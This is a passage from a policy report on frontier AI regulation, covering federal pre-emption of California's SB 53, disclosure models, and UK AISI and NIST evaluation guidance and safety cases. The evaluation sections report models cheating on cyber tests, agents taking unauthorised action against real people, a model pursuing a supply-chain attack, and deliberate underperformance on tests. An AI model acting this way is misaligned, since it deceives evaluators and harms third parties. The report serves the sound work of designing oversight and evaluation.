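Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the main federal efforts to limit state AI laws. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws. He also cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026, the White House proposed a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July, the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a statement that a law like Colorado's AI Act is pre-empted where it conflicts with federal regulation. EPIC,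 a privacy group, replied that the commission has no authority to override state law.

Political pressure has had some effect without a statute. In February, the White House wrote to Utah's Senate leader that a bill much like SB 53 was "unfixable", and the bill died in the state Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

The most direct threat to SB 53 was the FRONTIER Act, which a Democrat and a Republican in the House of Representatives introduced in July. It would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, the subjects that make up most of SB 53. On 19 November, Lori Trahan, one of the sponsors, published an outline that would instead make the federal rules a minimum and let more protective state laws stand. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group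 CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the full text has not appeared. Under Trahan's outline, California might have to defend each part of SB 53 as more protective than its federal equivalent.

*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January. This makes a law that simply removes state rules less likely, but the industry still argues for one standard. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, told a panel on 1 December that conflicting state rules are especially costly for smaller businesses. In the same article, Utah legislator Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote the failed bill, opposed even a temporary freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". The cost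 argument is fairly weak for SB 53, since its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

### Public disclosure or confidential reports

Supporters of SB 53's approach argue that publication disciplines companies better than confidential filing does. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. Publication also allows far more people to review a company's claims than the AI Office can employ. Researchers can compare companies' thresholds, former employees can recognise a false claim, and a company can't easily abandon a promise that its customers have read. California's case against OpenAI relies on comparing public assurances with later events.

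The main objection is that readers can't verify the published documents. ARI, an advocacy group, argues in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law provides no systematic way to check compliance, so enforcement has to rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. Public documents also have to leave out details that would help attackers, and a company that expects lawsuits has a reason to write as little as possible. A Model Report under the EU Code can include the transcripts and methods that a reviewer needs to find a bad test.

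California supplements publication with government verification. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving government bodies the power to verify their claims. It concludes that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Verification is still the weaker part of the approach, because SB 53 gives no state agency a power comparable to the Commission's power to test models.

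After the Hugging Face attack, regulators did not get a full account at first under either system. The AI Office had to send formal requests, and California issued subpoenas and then sued. Stanford law professor Daniel Ho told Myrow that the lawsuit could produce a fuller account through discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Discovery would take much longer than reading a Model Report, and a settlement could end the case before the public saw any of that account.

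Publication is probably better at exposing promises that a company visibly breaks, because outsiders can notice the breach without access to the model. It is much less useful for exposing a weak test that a company describes honestly but briefly. A confidential report works better for that, if the regulator has enough skilled staff to read the transcripts and challenge the method.

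## Using guidance from the UK AI Security Institute and NIST

The Code calls for state-of-the-art methods but names very few of them. Two government bodies publish much of the missing detail. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests advanced models for the British government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work inside NIST, the US standards institute. Neither body regulates model providers, and providers don't have to follow their guidance.

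### What weight the guidance has in the EU

Recital (d) of the Code comes closest to giving outside documents legal weight. Under it, signatories "may be able to rely on international standards" to the extent that these cover the Code's provisions. EU standardisation law uses that term for standards from ISO, IEC and ITU, so a British checklist or a NIST draft would not normally qualify.

Other references are narrower. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory listing its model's risks must consider relevant information from initiatives such as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, if the AI Office has endorsed them for this purpose. The measure doesn't cover how to test for those risks. Under Measure 7.3, the signatory reports how far its security measures align with international standards or other guidance, and Samwald and colleagues give a RAND report on securing model weights as the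 example. The glossary lists technical evaluation standards and public tools among the ways to show that a result is reproducible.

The indirect effect is probably larger. A signatory must keep a record of why it chose its method, and the AI Office can easily compare that method with a published government checklist. A signatory that skipped a listed step would need a reason. But following a checklist from 2024 does not show that a test in late 2026 is state of the art.

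Documents from the Network (now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science) should count for more than national ones because the EU is a member. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) reports that the AI Office was one of three members that ran the cybersecurity tests in a joint exercise on AI agents. The Network's first guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), cites the validity requirements of Appendix 3 of the Code.

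### Elicitation, and what to write down

UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* summarises a checklist that the institute uses across its teams. Researchers set a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They fix obvious failures, try the prompting techniques and tools that could help, and report both positive and negative results.

The institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as multiplying training computation by five to twenty would have. On that estimate, a well-elicited model trained with 10²⁵ operations could perform like an ordinarily prompted one trained with 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶.

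The protocol also helps with the Code's rule that testers must match the attackers in the risk scenario. It distinguishes attackers by their skill at elicitation, their knowledge of the field and their computing power. The criminal group in the scenario for the invented Model X lacks knowledge of the field but might well have computing power, so the provider should not limit the testers to a small computing budget.

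NAAIMES also says testers should divide their exercises into three separate sets: two to five exercises for first experiments, typically 70–80% for tuning prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the reported score. They should not look at the last set while tuning. If the provider of the invented Model X kept 25% of its 240 exercises for the reported score, that score would again be based on only 60 exercises, and the interval around a score of 10% would again reach the 20% tier.

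NAAIMES calls these percentages a rule of thumb and says that the absolute size of the sets matters more. The provider could tune on 60 exercises and report on 180, which would give an interval of about 6.4% to 15.3%.

Testers who tune on the same exercises they report results for will usually overstate what the model can do. This makes a claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability more cautious. It is more harmful in a comparison with an older reference model, because an inflated score for the older model can hide a real increase in the newer model's ability.

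For each run, NAAIMES recommends keeping:

- the purpose of the run: debugging, tuning or the final test
- the model version, the company that served it and whether safeguards were on
- prompts, sampling settings, reasoning effort and scoring rules
- the exact version of the test code
- full inputs and outputs, including those of any model that acted as grader
- settings that the testers tried and dropped, with their reasons

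The company serving the model belongs on the list because the same model can have materially different capabilities when different companies run it. A reviewer at the AI Office would probably learn most from the dropped settings, which show whether a low score was one of several results.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals for almost all evaluations and disclose their relationship with the developer. It also recommends sharing less detail with the public than with governments or the developer, because a full account of a jailbreak would show readers how to carry it out.

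### NIST's three documents

NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (AI 800-1) reached its second public draft in January 2025, the same month President Trump revoked the executive order behind it. The draft covers how a developer manages misuse, with appendices on chemical and biological risks and on cyber risks. A developer following it would record which misuse it anticipates, how it measured the risk and what it did about that risk before release. The draft is therefore more useful for writing a Framework than for running a test.

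NIST's AI 800-2 covers automated benchmark evaluations. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* invited comments on the initial draft until 31 March 2026, and the Network's guide still linked to that draft in July. The guide builds on the draft, so the records for both are much the same: the purpose of the test, what it measures, the protocol, the settings, the code and the uncertainty. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) presented research findings to NIST on how reliable AI agents are, which a single test run can't show.

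AI 800-3 is a published report on statistical analysis. It recommends generalised linear mixed models, which separate the model's ability from the difficulty of the questions. In the simplest form,

log( *p* / (1 − *p*) ) = ability of the model − difficulty of the exercise,

where *p* is the chance of success, and the difficulties vary randomly around an average. An evaluator using this method would record the statistical model, its assumptions and how much of the variation comes from the exercises rather than from repeated runs.

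The distinction matters when a provider repeats a small test many times. If *n* exercises each get *k* runs, the standard error of the average score is roughly

√( *B*/*n* + *W*/(*nk*) ),

where *B* is the variance between exercises and *W* the variance between runs of the same exercise. Suppose the invented Model X averages 10%, with *B* = 0.04 and *W* = 0.05. One run of 60 exercises gives a standard error of 3.9 percentage points, and ten runs of each reduce it only to 2.7. Running 600 different exercises once each would reduce it to 1.2. Both larger tests use 600 runs, but repeating an exercise says nothing about the exercises nobody wrote.

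NIST tried the method in a simulation and in an evaluation of 22 leading language models on three common benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. NIST reports that the mixed models in many cases measured uncertainty more precisely than current techniques, and that they also estimate how difficult each question is, which can expose weaknesses in a benchmark. The evaluation tested the method rather than the models' safety, as none of the three benchmarks measures the ability to carry out an attack. UK AISI has published a similar statistical method, HiBayES, which suits exercises that come in related groups.

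NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (2023) is also voluntary. It sorts an organisation's work on AI risk into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), but it is too general to settle how to test for a systemic risk.

### Inspect, and a warning from its makers

UK AISI released Inspect, its software for testing language models, as open source in April 2024. A tester can use it to write prompts, give a model tools, hold long conversations and have another model grade the answers. The institute has since published more of its testing software in an Engineering Playbook, and says researchers can adopt components separately. If a provider writes its tests in Inspect, the AI Office can rerun them without rebuilding the provider's software.

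Tests that use a common tool can still be unsound. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* lists several problems the institute found in 2026. Models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Raising the limit on computing power changed how capable agents appeared, so a score means little unless that limit is reported. In one routine cyber test, agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, and on 1 October it described new security measures and the work that remained. A provider that copies a government laboratory's methods still has to show that its own test environment is secure.

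### Five steps for testing safeguards

The Code requires mitigations that are "sufficiently robust" without saying how to show it. UK AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* (February 2025) proposes a sequence:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, which attackers they must stop and what the developer assumes.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop the system from producing harmful output, some keep attackers from getting access, and some keep the others effective over time.
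3. Gather evidence, for example from red-teaming or automated attacks, and have third parties collect or assess some of it.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because new jailbreaks appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and share the reasoning for criticism.

Steps 3 and 4 fit Appendix 3.3 of the Code well, since the appendix covers past circumvention and the chance that a mitigation will weaken. The provider of the invented Model X has some evidence for step 3 from its 40 failed attempts, but it has not yet said when it would test again or what result would make it restrict access. The principles leave the required level of robustness to the developer and do not cover theft of the model.

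### A safety case, step by step

Safety cases come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. In one common notation, a claim is a statement about the world, evidence supports it, and an argument explains why the evidence is enough. A "defeater" is a reason why the claim might be false despite the evidence. *How can safety cases be used to help with frontier AI safety?* (Buhl, Hilton and colleagues) presents safety cases as a way to implement companies' safety frameworks.

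The most detailed published template for the claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability comes from the institute and GovAI. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, argue from inability, meaning that the model could not cause the harm even without safeguards. Their argument runs as follows:

1. The top claim is that deploying the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk.
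2. The argument splits this into conventional and novel attacks. Nobody can test for attacks that do not yet exist, so the evidence there is monitoring, a procedure for revising the case and an emergency plan for taking the model offline.
3. Conventional attacks become risk models, each with an attacker, a method and a target. One example is a non-expert who uses the model to find and exploit weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The developer tests at least the easiest ones.
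4. Each risk model becomes a set of tasks with a threshold. The model must not raise a non-expert to the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice".
5. The developer shows that the tasks and thresholds are adequate, ideally by having people of known skill attempt them.
6. It chooses how to run the test: automatically, with some human help, or as a trial with human participants.
7. It presents the results, with evidence that the testers tried hard enough and that the model did not underperform on purpose.

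The defeaters, or reasons the argument could fail, are often the most useful part. For example, evaluators may choose tasks the model does badly. States may have private collections of software flaws that no tester can use for training. Some attack methods are secret, so a developer may need government help to identify its risk models.

The case for the invented Model X would be hard to support at step 5, because its provider derived the 20% tier from an estimate of damage and never had people of known skill attempt the same exercises. At step 6, the provider would also have had to consider a test with human help, which would have exposed the gap left by the word "unaided".

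A completed template would cover only part of the justification that the Code requires:

| | The template | The Code |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Cyber risk; the overall case is out of scope | Every identified risk, and the overall risk |
| Acceptable level | Determined outside the safety case, taking benefits into account | The provider sets and justifies its own criteria |
| Uncertainty | Claims are true or false; cautious thresholds allow for some error | An explicit safety margin |
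| Ways it could fail | Defeaters attached to particular claims | Foreseeable conditions under which the justification no longer holds |
| The decision | Not covered | How the provider decided, and who influenced it |

The fourth row pairs defeaters with the Code's conditions, but the two differ in timing. A defeater can mean that the argument is wrong today, while the Code's conditions are about what might undermine it later. A good Model Report would include both.

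Stating claims as true or false makes a long argument look stronger than it is. If a case depends on eight independent claims and the provider is 95% sure of each, it can be only about 66% sure that all eight are true. Goemans and colleagues suggest that future work assign probabilities to claims. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) examined the same kind of argument about cyber misuse and found confidence hard to quantify.

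The template also claims, without evidence, to cover every relevant aspect of the tasks and every main reason why testers might underestimate a model. *Declare and Justify* (2024) argues that regulation should make developers state and justify such assumptions, many of which nobody can currently justify well, and that development should stop when the justification is inadequate. The Code requires providers to explain their assumptions about use and to stop if they cannot find the risk acceptable, but it does not require them to stop whenever an assumption is weak.

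A larger problem is that the inability argument gets weaker as models improve. UK AISI's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* acknowledges that confidence in the argument should fall as test results approach a danger threshold, and that more capable models will need arguments about safeguards too. In 2024 Goemans and colleagues considered current models very unlikely to be capable of deliberate underperformance. Models now often recognise tests, so a provider can no longer treat the part of step 7 on deliberate underperformance as a formality. A provider can no longer use the inability argument for cyber risk with a model like GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI has judged to meet its critical cyber threshold.

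*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) notes that safety cases for AI alignment often focus on catastrophic risks. A provider that has identified a different systemic risk, such as large-scale discrimination, therefore has few examples to follow.

### Where the guidance runs out

The table pairs the Code's main evidence requirements with the most specific British or American guidance. It includes the Network's guide, which both countries support.

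| Code requirement | Most specific guidance | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Risk scenarios (2.2) | Goemans and colleagues: attacker, method, target | A comparable template for manipulation |
| Risk estimates (3.4) | The example safety case for misuse safeguards by Clymer and colleagues | A method for loss of control or manipulation |
| Internal validity (Appendix 3.1) | AI 800-2 draft, AI 800-3 and NAAIMES | Rules for trials with people, for which NAAIMES refers readers to RAND |
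| External validity (Appendix 3.1) | Baseline experiments in the template of Goemans and colleagues | An accepted way to show that a score predicts real attacks |
| Reproducibility (Appendix 3.1) | Inspect; the records that NAAIMES recommends | Little, for automated tests |
| Elicitation (Appendix 3.2) | The checklist from UK AISI | A rule for when testers have tried hard enough |
| Deliberate underperformance (Appendix 3.2) | A comparison of ten detection methods by UK AISI | A procedure that reliably rules it out |
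| Effectiveness of mitigations (Appendix 3.3) | The five steps from UK AISI | A required level of robustness |
| Risk tiers and safety margin (4.1) | **Neither body offers a number or formula** | Everything specific |
| Justification for proceeding (7.2) | The inability template; the misuse safety case | A way to combine separate risks into an overall judgement |

The guidance is most detailed on how to run and record an automated test, and least detailed on what to conclude from it. This is partly deliberate. Goemans and colleagues treat the acceptable level of risk as a value judgement outside their method, and NAAIMES excludes the interpretation of results. The Code leaves both to the provider, who will therefore find these parts of a Model Report the hardest to support with outside guidance.

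### Progress towards standards

A harmonised European standard would eventually replace the Code. But the Commission's original request to the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, covered high-risk AI systems, not the evaluation of general-purpose models. For now, most of the visible progress on evaluation comes from the Network.

The Network's members met in San Diego in December 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced the Network's new name and the UK's role as coordinator. The Network published a list of agreed practices and open questions in February 2026 and completed its first guide in July.

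The guide covers existing automated tests, mainly of capabilities. It leaves out red-teaming of safeguards, tests of a model's tendencies, trials with people and advice on building new tests. It also doesn't cover agents separately, though it says that many of its practices apply to them. Providers of the most capable models need nearly everything the guide leaves out. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says the Network will next give particular attention to agents.

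The AI Office is also working on how much testing is enough. The European Commission's *New paper in Science* (2026) describes a paper that the AI Office wrote with the Joint Research Centre on getting useful information about risk without an excessive burden. NIST has begun testing models on unseen data, which guards against high scores from memorising a public benchmark. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance on Blind Test*, the programme starts with models that process images as well as text, so it will not immediately help with the Code's four specified risks.

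### Could one evidence file serve every jurisdiction?

A single file would save providers money and let regulators compare results. *Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) argues that the AI Office and the UK institute could benefit from developing standards together. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the Code may indicate which norms will shape expectations worldwide. Companies' safety policies already have a good deal in common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) covers policies from twelve developers and also refers to guidance from the Code and SB 53.

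However, governments don't all want the same thing from shared methods. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part in the Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and counter authoritarian influence, and that it will advocate for US interests there. Governments with different aims can still agree on confidence intervals, but they are much less likely to agree on how much risk is acceptable. ISED raises a different concern, that overly rigid reporting rules could encourage gaming or limit innovation.

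The legal questions also differ, because the AI Office needs to know whether the risk is acceptable, while SB 53 mainly concerns whether a company's conduct matches its public statements. Even an official test result does not establish whether the risk is acceptable. When US AISI and UK AISI (2024) jointly tested OpenAI's o1, they warned readers not to take the results as an indication of whether the model was safe or appropriate for release. A provider can cite such a test as evidence of what the model could do, but not as government approval.

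The sensible compromise is for the provider to keep one set of evidence and write a separate argument from it for each jurisdiction. The archive could hold the test code, settings, transcripts and intervals, in enough detail to satisfy the most demanding regulator. The provider could then use it for both a Model Report for the EU and a public transparency report for California. It would have to check the two reports against each other, because a transcript filed with one could easily disprove an optimistic summary in the other.
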